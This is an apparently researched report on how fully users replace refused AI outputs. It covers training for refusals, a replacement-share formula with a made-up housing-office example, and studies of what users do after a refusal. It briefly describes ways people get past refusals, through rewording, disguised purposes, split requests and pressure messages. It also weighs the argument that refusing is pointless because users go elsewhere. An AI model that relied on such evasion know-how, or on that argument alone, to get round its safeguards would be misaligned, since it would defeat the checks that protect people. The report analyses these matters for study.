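# How fully users replace a frontier AI model that refuses a task

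## What counts as replacing a model that refuses?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to write, program, look things up and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks unattended. In this report, a refusal means that a model or the company providing it declines all or part of a requested task for reasons of policy or values. Failing at a task for lack of skill or tools does not count as a refusal.

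A user whose request is refused often still wants the task done and has other ways to do it. Rival companies sell models of similar ability, anyone with enough hardware can run an openly released model, and a person can still do most office work. The substitute is whatever does the task after the refusal, whether that is another model, a person, or the same model asked in a different way. How completely substitutes make up for refusals matters to the companies that decide when their models should decline, because a refusal that everyone gets around annoys users without protecting anyone.

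### Where refusals come from

The most familiar kind of refusal is learned behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to refuse. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples that reason through the written safety policy before answering a request. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good answers. In OpenAI's older method, a good answer to a forbidden request was a flat refusal, so whether the model refused depended on whether the request looked forbidden.

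How harmful a request looks depends on its wording. OpenAI's o3, a model trained in the older way, received two requests for the same calculations about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in a single sentence when the request began more bluntly, with "Tell me how to".

Other refusals come from software around the model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, real-time safeguards may block or limit certain outputs, and a block does not in itself mean that the user broke a rule. Security researchers and life scientists can apply to have these safeguards adjusted, in which case they replace the blocked model with the same model behind a looser filter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and encountered a filter in 2% of cases.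 When this happens, the user gets an error message, and the model offers no explanation or alternative.

A provider can also refuse by contract. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids many uses, from weapons development to academic dishonesty, and customers who break the rules may lose access. The model may still do a forbidden task well, and the company may find out later or never, so the rule affects only customers who read it and comply and those the company catches. For a business or public body with lawyers, this may well be the refusal that matters most, since it can end a project before anyone types a prompt.

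### Full refusals and partial answers

A model can give a partial answer, which does the acceptable part of a request and leaves out the rest. OpenAI moved its training toward partial answers with GPT-5, using a new method that Yuan and colleagues call "safe-completion". The model learns to pick one of three responses: a direct answer when the request is harmless, high-level guidance without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives when it cannot safely do even part of the task.

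The scoring rule changed accordingly. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

An unsafe answer (*s* = 0) scores zero, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe answer's score equals its helpfulness, so a bare "I can't help with that" scores poorly even where full compliance would be worse. Helpfulness can be indirect, so a well-explained refusal that offers a useful alternative also scores above zero.

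The OpenAI team trained two versions of a model resembling its o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training but otherwise identical, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. An automated grader rated the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, where a hard refusal scores 1 and an answer that partly addresses the request scores 3. On prompts with malicious intent, the safe-completion version scored more than a point higher. Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts and found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the time. The rest were ties. They judged the two versions about equally safe.

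A user whose partial answer covers the safe four-fifths of a job needs a substitute only for the remaining fifth. The user may not bother to find one, though this is a guess, if a natural one. OpenAI measured how useful the answers were but did not track which users went elsewhere.

The share of answers counted as partial depends on the definition. Li and colleagues classify responses by what they deliver, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and don't give one. On their harmful prompts, models complied fully 17% of the time, complied partially 4%, and declined 77%. But 39% of the refusals contained some substantive alternative, such as safer information on the same subject. Yuan and colleagues would give such a response a 3 if it advanced the user's goal, the same score as a partial answer. Li and colleagues' narrower count is better for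 measuring replacement, because a user who receives an alternative still lacks what they asked for. However, the 4% figure understates how many users got something useful. Because the prompts were harmful by design, none of these rates carries over to everyday work.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed six people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support. The interviewees distinguished "hard" refusals, which are blunt system messages, from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation to another topic. One preferred hard refusals because they were easy to recognise, whereas a soft refusal could pass for ordinary conversation. This matters for replacement because a user who does not notice that the model has left something out has no reason to look for it elsewhere.

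### The replaceability argument

One argument against refusing is that the user will get the task done elsewhere, so the refusal changes nothing and there is no reason to refuse.

The claim that users can replace a model that refuses is factual and can be checked, and it will be truer of some tasks than of others. To conclude that refusing "changes nothing", one would also have to show that the substitute does the work equally well, at the same price and without delay. Whether the conclusion would follow even then is an ethical question. Testing the argument requires evidence on substitutes.

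AI companies already give the argument some weight. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, lists counterfactual impact among the things a model should consider when it weighs a possible harm. Its example is a request for freely available information. But Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want the model to be more hesitant if someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find the instructions elsewhere.

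They also point out that a model receives the same message from many people, so its way of responding works more like a policy than a single choice. They suggest imagining that 1,000 users have sent the request. The argument's first sentence, "the user will get the task done elsewhere," then has to be true of all of them. Some will find a substitute within a minute, others will find a bad one, and some will give up. A refusal can therefore fail to stop the most determined user and still change what happens overall.

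### What the user does next

The easiest response to a refusal is to reword the request. A user might explain what the work is for, drop an alarming phrase or ask for less. Rewording can be entirely honest, and the two pyrotechnics prompts show that it can be enough to get past the refusal.

Jailbreaking a model is different from replacing it. The user tries to get the same model to do the task by disguising its purpose, inventing a false context or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to circumvent their safeguards, so a user who tries this puts their account at risk.

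Users can instead switch to another model. Often they send only the refused request to a rival and keep using their usual provider for everything else. Migration, in which a person or organisation moves its work to the rival for good, is a much bigger step. Some organisations run software that automatically passes refused requests to a second model.

A user can replace the model with human labour by doing the work themselves, giving it to a colleague or paying somebody to do it. Or the user may give up, leaving the task undone.

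All of these except giving up are attempts that can fail. A second model may also refuse, or it may do the job worse. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini after a refusal and found that it "couldn't go as deep as I wanted", though it did offer some guidance. A tally of users who switched would count this person as a success for the replaceability argument, even though the replacement was only partial. The quantity of interest is the replacement share, the fraction of the refused output that somebody or something produces anyway, adjusted for quality and delay. The rest is the refusal's remaining effect. The number of people who try again is much easier to measure, but it is only an upper limit on the number who succeed.

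### A town housing office

In an invented example, a town's housing office manages several hundred rented homes. Every week tenants report broken boilers, leaking roofs, mould, and front doors that will not lock. The office asks a model to read the reports, decide which repairs come first, and send the list straight to the contractors without staff checking it. The model declines to set priorities that take effect without review, but offers to draft a ranking, with reasons, for a housing officer to approve. This is a partial answer that withholds the final decision.

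The request is plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, from the US privacy research group EPIC, reports that 20 agencies in Washington, D.C. use AI and automated decision-making for decisions such as who can get public housing or benefits.

Whether current contracts would forbid it depends on the provider. OpenAI bars customers from automating, without human review, high-stakes actions that materially affect someone's safety or access to essential services, and it lists housing and essential government services among the sensitive areas. Deciding when to repair a family's heating in January would seem to qualify. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review decisions on rental applications, tenancies and evictions, but its housing entry does not mention repairs. It also exempts cases where the model only applies a fixed rule, so an office with a written rule such as "gas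 leaks first, then heating, then roofs" might not need a reviewer.

The delegation looks harmless in a single office, where the model may well rank repairs better than a tired clerk does, and a tenant whose boiler is too far down the list can ring the office. The worry is what happens when many offices do the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because people vote and partly because states cannot run without them. Human officials apply rules with discretion, and they can question or refuse an order. If AI systems replace these officials one at a time, even for sound reasons of cost and speed, the state depends less on people and has less incentive to look after its citizens. This can happen even if every system works properly and follows its local instructions exactly.

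This is an argument about incentives, and its evidence is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including this one. The full thesis ends in a permanent loss of human control, but the housing example relies only on the more modest idea that individually harmless delegations can together shift who decides.

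Some evidence suggests that people like to hand decisions over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Claude and found that a small but meaningful number could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But in early trials for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support users' control over their own lives, models consistently declined to make major life decisions for people who said they would act on the answer. The housing office case is different because the decisions affect tenants, who are not part of the conversation.

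The example also shows that "replaced" can mean either that the office gets the work done another way or that it hands the decision to another model. If the office turns to a rival model that sends out the list unreviewed, it gets exactly what the first model refused to provide. If a clerk ranks the repairs instead, the tenants still get a list, perhaps a day later, but a person has made the decision, which was the purpose of the refusal. This distinction wouldn't matter for a request for a weapon design, because the design would be harmful whoever drew it up.

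Plainly dangerous requests are also easier to decide. Askell and colleagues draw absolute lines around a few, such as serious help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on power grids. One complete answer in the wrong hands could be catastrophic, so a refusal has an obvious purpose even if it stops only a few people. Their list includes attempts to disempower humanity, but a town that wants its boilers fixed is not attempting that. If a model refuses the town, tenants may also wait longer for repairs. Any harm would come from thousands of offices making the same choice, so a single refusal would barely reduce it, even if this office could find no substitute. The office probably could find one, since sorting repair reports is routine work for a modern model.

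## How do you calculate what a refusal still changes?

Suppose housing offices across the country make the same request, and the model refuses them all. Some offices will still get the list they wanted, some will get a worse or later one, and some will get none. Measuring what the refusals changed means combining these outcomes into a single number. Economists who study competition have worked out part of the method, because they often need to know where customers go when a product becomes unavailable.

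### Where the customers go

The diversion ratio is the fraction of a product's departing customers who go to one particular rival. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines it as the number of "switchers" divided by the number of "leavers". If 100 people stop buying a product and 30 of them buy a certain rival, the diversion ratio to that rival is 0.3. Competition authorities use the measure to assess mergers. If the ratio between two merging firms' products is high, the merged firm could raise the price of one product and keep many of the customers who leave it, because they would buy the other.

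Some leavers buy no rival product. They take the outside option, which for AI means using none of the available models. Each leaver makes one choice, so the diversion ratios to all the rivals and the outside option add up to 1.

Conlon and Mortimer (2019), in an earlier draft of *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, measured this directly with vending machines. They removed four popular snacks, one at a time, from about 60 machines for four to six weeks and compared sales with ordinary weeks. When they removed Snickers, 18% of the lost sales went to Peanut M&Ms, 16% to Twix and 23% to the outside option, meaning the customer bought nothing from the machine. Across the four removals, the outside option's share ranged from 21% to 36%.

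These figures depend heavily on the rule that the ratios must add up to 1. In the raw data, the outside option took 47% to 50%, and many snacks had negative diversion ratios because ordinary swings in demand were larger than the effect of removing one snack. For Snickers, requiring every ratio to be positive and the total to be 1 halved the outside option's share. Vending machines record every sale, and it was still hard to count the people who walked away. It will be harder to count the users who give up after a refusal.

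Diversion ratios also leave out much of what matters here. A user who rewords a request and stays with the same model isn't counted as leaving. Switching to a far worse product counts the same as switching to an equally good one. The outside option includes both an office where a clerk ranks the repairs by hand and one where nobody ranks them. An authority reviewing a merger can ignore that difference because neither office is buying anything.

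### From switching to replacement

Start with 100 refused requests and count how many end with somebody producing the refused output anyway. If 60 do, a crude replacement share is 0.6. This treats a poor substitute as equal to a good one, so the next step is to multiply each result by its quality relative to what the first model would have produced if it had complied. The last step is to multiply by a factor for delay, which is 1 when the result comes as soon as the original would have and falls toward 0 as lateness makes it less useful. Adding up all the responses gives the replacement share, R:

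R = p₁q₁d₁ + p₂q₂d₂ + p₃q₃d₃ + …

Here *p* is the fraction of refused requests that end in a given response, *q* is the relative quality of the result and *d* is the delay factor. The remaining effect, E, is whatever the substitutes fail to replace:

E = 1 − R

Each request counts once, under the user's final response to the refusal. A user who rewords the request twice without success and then gets the work from a rival is counted as going to a rival, while one who tries three models without success is counted as giving up. Quality is capped at 1 because a rival cannot replace more than all of the refused output, even if it does the job better than the first model would have.

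When the first model gives a partial answer, the formula applies only to the part it withheld. If that part is a fifth of the job and substitutes replace half of that part, the refusal still changes a tenth of the job.

The formula does not include money. A user who pays twice as much to get the same result just as quickly has completely replaced the refused output, and the extra cost is a separate harm. Price affects R only by deterring some users from getting a replacement.

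### The housing offices in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Offices send a model 100 requests to rank repairs and pass the list to contractors without review. The model refuses them all. In 40 cases the office drops the idea, and contractors keep taking jobs in the order the reports arrived. In 25 cases staff reword the request until the same model accepts it, and the list is 0.9 as good as the one they first asked for. In the other 35 cases they go to another provider, whose model produces lists 0.8 as good. Nobody loses time, so *d* is 1 in every case.

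| What the office does | Fraction of requests | Relative quality | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the idea | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewords the request | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Goes to another provider | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.505 |

The replacement share is 0.505 and the remaining effect is 0.495. The offices still got a list for 60 of the 100 requests, but the refusals removed about half of the output. Of that loss, 0.40 comes from the offices that gave up and the other 0.095 from the lower quality of the substitutes. Since neither *q* nor *d* can exceed 1, the remaining effect is never smaller than the fraction of requests that users drop.

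Suppose that in 20 of the 40 offices that dropped the idea, a clerk ranks the repairs by hand, and the lists are 0.9 times as good. This adds 0.18 to the replacement share, so the remaining effect falls from 0.495 to 0.315. But if the refusal was meant to keep a person in charge of the decision, the clerks' lists don't count as replacements, and the remaining effect stays at 0.495.

Reworded requests raise the same problem. If, in the original figures, the model accepted 15 of the 25 reworded requests because the office had added a staff review, those 15 lists would not replace anything objectionable. With the other 10 reworded requests counted at 0.9 and the 35 requests made elsewhere at 0.8, the replacement share is 0.37 and the remaining effect is 0.63. A company that checked only whether users eventually got a list would miss the part of the effect that comes from those 15 requests.

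This version should arguably leave out quality, because an unreviewed list that is 0.8 as good takes the decision away from staff just as fully as a perfect one, and tenants may fare worse under it. If unreviewed lists are counted without weighting them by quality, 45 of the 100 still go out, so the remaining effect is 0.55. Weighting by quality makes more sense when better output does more harm, as with instructions for a weapon, or when the aim is to measure what the user lost.

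### When a substitute is good enough

So far a list that is 0.8 as good has counted as 0.8 of a list, but many tasks do not work this way. A program that fails its tests may be worthless even if nine-tenths of the code is right.

The remaining effect depends on the list quality the housing offices require, even when they do exactly the same things. If they will act only on lists of quality 0.85 or more, the 35 lists from the other provider don't count, so the replacement share drops to 0.225 and the remaining effect rises to 0.775. If they will accept 0.8, the remaining effect goes back to 0.495. If any list above 0.7 serves them as well as the original would have, all 60 replacements count in full and the remaining effect is 0.40.

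When there is a threshold, the average quality of the substitutes is not enough to calculate the remaining effect. Suppose half of the 35 lists from the other provider were perfect and half scored 0.6. Their average would still be 0.8, but half would now pass the 0.85 mark, and the remaining effect would be 0.60 instead of 0.775. Comparing models only by their average scores can give a badly wrong estimate of how replaceable they are for all-or-nothing work.

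In all these versions, a person has to do something after the refusal. With automatic fallback, software immediately sends the refused request to a second model. If it reroutes 95 of the 100 requests successfully, at 0.95 of the original quality, and the other five fail, the replacement share is 0.9025 and the remaining effect is about 0.10. For an office with this set-up, the claim that refusing changes nothing is nearly true, provided the second model accepts nearly everything the first one refuses.

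### Delay as lost use

A late substitute may be as good as the original once it arrives. What the user has lost is the use they would have had in the meantime. When that use ends on a fixed date, the delay factor is:

d = 1 − (delay ÷ useful life)

Suppose an office wants a ranking system for a repairs contract that has two years left. If moving to another provider takes three months, the office loses 3 of the 24 months, or 12.5% of the use, so *d* is 0.875. If all 35 requests that went elsewhere lose the same share of use, their contribution falls from 0.28 to 0.245, and the remaining effect rises from 0.495 to 0.53.

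A much shorter delay can matter just as much. If the office needs a new list every week, a list that comes a day late has lost a seventh of its useful life, or about 14%. A report due on Friday may be useless if it arrives on Monday. The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to how long the work stays useful, so a figure such as "users lost three months" means little by itself.

The formula also simplifies by treating every day of use as equally valuable. A week without a working system matters more in January, when boilers fail, than in June. If there is no fixed end date, the office can run its system for two full years from the later start, so it loses only the time spent waiting.

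### Why price data are a poor guide

Prices and sales are much easier to observe than refusals, so one might try to estimate replacement from them. Economists usually use elasticities to describe how sales respond to prices. A product's own-price elasticity is the percentage by which its sales fall when its price rises by 1%. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage by which a rival's sales rise as a result.

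Neither is a diversion ratio. A given percentage of a large rival's sales is more people than the same percentage of a small rival's, so the conversion needs market shares as well. With both elasticities written as positive numbers:

diversion ratio = (cross-price elasticity ÷ own-price elasticity) × (rival's share ÷ product's share)

Conlon and Mortimer give an example with two rivals. One has a cross-price elasticity of 0.03 and 10% of the market, and the other has an elasticity of 0.01 and 35% of the market. More customers switch to the larger rival, despite its lower elasticity.

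Own-price elasticities are even less help for estimating how many people give up. In Conlon and Mortimer's model of the US car market, about 20% of the buyers who stop choosing a particular car after a small price rise buy no car at all. When the economists left out differences in buyers' price sensitivity, that share rose to about 89%, although the typical own-price elasticity hardly changed. *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets* (2026) compares two newer demand models that also produce similar average elasticities, but their estimates of diversion to the outside option are 16.4% and 8.5%.

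Even an accurate diversion ratio from a price rise can be wrong for a refusal, because the two affect different people. A small price rise drives away the customers who care most about price, while a refusal affects everyone who makes the request, much as if the product had vanished. Conlon and Mortimer show that a given person's next choice is the same either way, but the mix of people making that choice is different. When they simulated removing a car from the market, about 15% of its buyers went without a car, compared with 20% of the buyers driven away by a price rise. The buyers most sensitive to price have low incomes and are also the most likely to go without a car.

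AI users differ in a similar way. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, and found that overall demand responds little to price. But this average combines businesses that will pay a lot for critical tasks with hobbyists who readily move to cheaper models.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 50 hobbyist and 50 business users, and that without it 80% of the hobbyists and 20% of the businesses would give up the task. If the model refuses all of them, 50 of the 100 give up. A small price rise might drive away nine hobbyists for every business, and 74% of those who left would give up. Using the price data to predict the effect of the refusal would therefore give an estimate of 74% instead of 50%. If the hobbyists were instead the users most willing to try another model, the estimate would be too low.

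Removing a whole product is a closer but still imperfect match for a refusal. A refusal usually blocks one kind of task and leaves the rest of the service running, so the user has less reason to leave. Also, when a vending machine runs out of Snickers, anyone can still buy a Twix, but a second AI model may refuse the same request as the first.

Evidence on AI models comes mostly from new releases. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which uses OpenRouter data from early 2025, may offer the first evidence on diversion between language models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell while use of rival companies' models barely changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes the same pattern more generally. But unlike people who choose to try a new model, people who are refused had already chosen to stay with the one they were using.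 Users who rarely leave Claude for a new Gemini model may still go straight to Gemini when Claude refuses them.

### The missing measurements

No published study has followed refused requests to see how each one ended, so nobody has measured the full set of *p* values. A provider can see in its logs when a user rewords a request, but if the user stops writing, it cannot tell whether they gave up, did the work themselves or opened a rival's app.

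Surveys could fill some of this gap. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority often has trouble finding enough shoppers who would leave a store over a price rise, so it asks shoppers what they would do if the store closed. A survey of people whose requests a model has just refused could improve on this by asking what they actually did.

The quality term, by contrast, is missing because measuring it requires the output the first model would have produced, and a refusal leaves none. Where Anthropic has loosened the filter for approved researchers, the model's answers to them could serve as the standard. Ordinary comparisons between models are a weaker guide because users do not send refused tasks to rivals at random. They presumably pick the tasks and rivals that look most likely to work.

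To measure the effect of delay, a study would have to record both how long the substitute took and how long the result would have stayed useful. Nobody has done this for refusals either.

The fraction of requests that users drop is probably the most valuable of these numbers to measure first. In the original housing example, the remaining effect would fall by 0.08 if 10 of the 40 offices that gave up went to the other provider instead. It would fall by only 0.07 if all 35 of the other provider's lists were perfect.

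## What do people do after a chatbot refuses?

No study follows refused requests to their final outcome, but several show part of what happens next. The largest use public chat logs.

### The next message

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two sets of chat logs to see whether people kept writing after a refusal. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where visitors picked a model from a list.

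Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever reply they get, so a direct comparison of refused and answered requests would be misleading. Kireyev instead uses the randomness in how models generate text, because the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. For example, ten conversations with one version of GPT-4 began with exactly the same request for a cartoon episode about hypnosis, and the model refused nine times and answered once. Among prompts this similar, chance largely decides who gets a refusal, so any difference in what users do next is probably due to the refusal.

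The study produced 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model in one set of logs. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. In the raw data, users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be chance.

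Many users stop after one message anyway, so these drops are larger when measured as a share of the users who would have continued. In the seven cases with a clear effect, Kireyev's figures imply that refusals cut the number of users who continued by 24% to 51%. With a January 2024 version of GPT-4, about 31% of users would have written again after an answer, and about 21% wrote again after a refusal.

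Users who continued after a refusal mostly kept pursuing the same request. An AI judge classified 3,046 messages that followed refusals. Excluding blank messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% were attempts to jailbreak the model or pressure it into complying. Jailbreak attempts made up only 6.5% of the messages that followed answers.

In ordinary conversations, people move on to a new request more often. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted WildChat messages of all kinds and found that, after the first message of each conversation, about 43% were further attempts at an earlier request and 55% asked for something new. The comparison with Kireyev's 78% is rough because the two studies used different categories and Kireyev looked only at conversations that began with a somewhat risky prompt.

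Kireyev did not count how many of the renewed attempts succeeded. In a spot check of one group of persistent GPT-3.5 users, the model often produced the refused content in its next reply. Answers obtained by bypassing a safeguard may be worse than ordinary ones, so even a successful attempt may replace only part of the refused output.

Reactions also depend on who is using the model, so there is probably no single figure for how many people a refusal deters. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev had enriched with risky prompts.

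These numbers should not be applied directly to today's commercial products, as Kireyev also warns. Both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing models, and the study covers only English conversations. The newest model in it, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025. Its refusals had no measurable effect on whether users continued, but the logs come from only about 1,000 users. Kireyev's definition of a refusal also includes replies where the model declined because it couldn't do the task.

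### What silence can mean

After the January 2024 version of GPT-4 refused a request, about 79 of every 100 users wrote nothing more in that conversation. If the overall pattern holds for this model, about 17 of the other 21 tried again, and 4 did something else, such as complaining or changing the subject.

After a refusal, 79 of 100 users send no further message, compared with 69 after an answer. Many of the 69 presumably have what they came for, but users who stop after a refusal leave the conversation without it. Any of the 79 may have dropped the task, done it by hand or asked another model, so the drop from 31 to 21 in users who continue doesn't mean that ten people gave up.

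Kireyev's study is the most careful measurement of what refusals do to real conversations, but it is compatible with a replacement share anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The share would be 0 if all 17 renewed attempts failed and the 79 silent users gave up. It would be 0.96 if all 17 succeeded and the silent users got equally good results elsewhere without delay.

Users who stop replying after a refusal may not have left the chatbot. In the three largest WildChat samples, Kireyev paired refused prompts with nearly identical ones that the model had answered. In 77% to 84% of the pairs, both prompts came from the same IP address. Kireyev does not report which prompt came first, but some people who abandon a conversation after a refusal are probably opening a new one and asking again.

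### When the model lacks the ability

Studies of students follow individual users more closely. However, they mostly record cases of inability, not refusals.

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, a total of 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. About 7% of the classified turns were "stated limitations", mostly replies that ChatGPT could not browse the web, had no current information or had no personal experience.

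Some students reworded their requests. One asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how a person could answer the question, received an outline, and then got a sample answer. Working around the limitation took two extra turns. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book, but it could not see the images. That student replied with an insult and ended the conversation. It is unclear from the log whether the student compared the pages some other way.

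The researchers also tested whether stated limitations predicted later use, and got two results that seem to conflict. In their first model, a one-standard-deviation increase in stated limitations in one week tended to be followed by about 12 fewer messages from the student the next week, after adjusting for the student's other activity. In their second model, which estimated how long students kept using ChatGPT, stated limitations were associated with longer use (hazard ratio 0.03).

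A hazard is the chance that something ends in a given week if it has not already ended. The hazard ratio is the factor by which that chance changes when a behaviour increases by one unit, so a ratio of 1 means no change and 0.03 means the chance is 97% lower. Taken literally, the result means that students who ran into more limitations were far less likely to stop using ChatGPT.

This result is weak evidence. A student counts as "stopping" when their donated record ends, and every record ends when the student hands it over, so a student who went back to ChatGPT the next morning would still count as having stopped. The model estimates 23 effects from 36 students, which is too many for any one estimate to be reliable. Students with longer records may also have had more time to run into limitations.

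Ammari and colleagues reconcile the two results by suggesting that students who reword their requests stay, while others leave. The examples fit this explanation, but they also fit others. For instance, a quiet week may follow a busy one because a student has finished an assignment. A fall in messages to ChatGPT also does not show whether students stopped the work or moved it elsewhere.

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, came closer to recording how tasks ended. They built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they were trying to do and how it went. In a two-week pilot, 25 college students submitted 194 usable conversations, of which 45 (23%) failed to meet the student's goal.

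Ojewale and colleagues describe a user's options after a bad answer as abandoning the task, switching tools or putting in more effort. In their notes, one student reported stopping because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting", and another reported writing the code by hand. Many persisted, and failed conversations averaged about six user messages, compared with three in successful ones. The pilot did not measure how often students chose each option.

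Only one of the 45 failures fell under "refusal or capability limit", and it was a capability limit. The student wanted a solution inside Google Docs, and ChatGPT could not work within its constraints. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about policy refusals. It does show that asking students can identify those who finish the work by hand. From the transcript alone, their conversations would look like any others that stopped.

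Why a model refuses could well affect what users do next. Someone who learns that a model cannot see images knows to look for one that can. Someone whose request breaks a rule may expect other models to refuse it too, or may feel accused and give up. The student studies do not test these guesses.

### Accepting the refusal

Asking people about refusals can reveal what they do after leaving the chat. In August 2025, Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had met refusals. The researchers asked them about the circumstances and their emotional reactions, but do not report how many reworded their requests, switched to something else or gave up.

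One of the six users interviewed moved from ChatGPT to Gemini and found it shallower. Others came to accept what had happened. One was angry at first but later thought ChatGPT had been right to recommend getting help, and mentioned living ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another decided that the machine was just trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

In the formula for the replacement share, both of these people count as dropping the request if they looked no further, but their situations are very different. For the first, the refusal may have worked as intended, because it pointed towards human help that was within reach. The second accepted the refusal and got no help from anyone. A high remaining effect can therefore include people who benefited from the refusal as well as people who got no help.

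Referring people to a professional works only if they can and will go. One user had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age when ChatGPT said it could not give medical advice and suggested a doctor. He found this infantilising. Another avoided crisis lines because of worries about privacy and police visits. Such users may not turn to a human substitute even when one is available.

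Opinions of refusals may also soften with time. Participants in the survey rated the effect of refusals in example scenarios on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07, or about neutral, for the long term. The scenarios were mostly negative cases that the researchers had found online, so the ratings don't measure how refusals usually turn out. But they suggest that what users say they did after a refusal may depend on when someone asks them.

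Six interviews can't show how common any of these responses is. The participants volunteered, and people with strong feelings about refusals may have been more likely to. Someone seeking emotional support may also respond differently from a worker who has to finish a spreadsheet by a deadline and is less free to decide, on reflection, that the refusal was for the best.

### How much people dislike refusals

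There is far more evidence on what people think of refusals than on what they do after them. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one or declare a tie. A trained classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds, such as lacking access to current data.

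| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Users disliked both kinds of refusal, but they disliked ethical ones more. When an ethical refusal appeared beside an ordinary answer, users preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. They preferred replies that raised an ethical concern but then attempted the task 38% of the time, about as often as ordinary answers. This suggests that users mind not having the task attempted more than they mind the moral comment, although the two kinds of reply may have followed different kinds of prompt.

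Refusals did better when the prompt was clearly sensitive, and when the reply was longer and more relevant to the request. Length may also affect whether users continue the conversation. In Kireyev's logs for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6.

A vote in Chatbot Arena is a poor guide to whether someone will look for a substitute. When one model refuses and the other answers, the substitute is already on the screen, and choosing it takes one click. The votes show that people prefer an answer when getting it takes no extra effort. Opening another service, explaining the task again and checking the result is more work, and some people who voted against a refusal would not bother. Pasch also left out conversations with more than one user message, where a retry would have shown up.

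Controlled studies of people's reactions to refusals have a similar limit. Kireyev cites a study by Wester and colleagues (2024), with about 105 participants, and *Let Them Down Easy!* by Zheng and colleagues (2025), with about 480. Both asked participants for ratings, which can help a company choose less irritating wording but do not show whether the person then goes to a rival.

Complaints inside the chat are also an unreliable signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals were about equally common among replies that drew negative feedback, replies that drew positive feedback, and a random sample. Many people who dislike a refusal may leave without saying so. If so, a company that relies on complaints would underestimate how often its refusals send users away.

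### Why one provider's logs are not enough

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has much better records than the public collections. It can follow an account for months and see whether the user comes back. Even so, several very different outcomes look the same from inside one company. Suppose the housing office's usual model refuses to send out repair lists without review:

| What the office does next | What the usual provider sees | What a rival sees |
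|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request in the same chat | Another message | Nothing |
| Drops the idea | Silence | Nothing |
| Has a clerk rank the repairs | Silence | Nothing |
| Takes this one task to a rival | Silence, then other work as usual | A new request |
| Moves all its work to the rival | Silence, then an inactive account | A new regular customer |

If the office stops sending messages after a refusal and returns the next day to draft a letter, it has not moved completely to another model. It may still have made a detour, taking the refused request to another model while continuing to use the original for everything else. Even an inactive account is ambiguous, since the office may have changed provider because of price or stopped using AI altogether.

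When a user asks a rival company's model to rank repairs after another model has refused, the rival's logs contain the request but no sign of the refusal, unless the user mentions it. To link the request to the refusal, the companies would have to match users across their services, which would raise privacy and commercial objections.

Misuse investigations have the same problem, because a provider can examine what an account did before it was blocked but not what the user did elsewhere afterwards.

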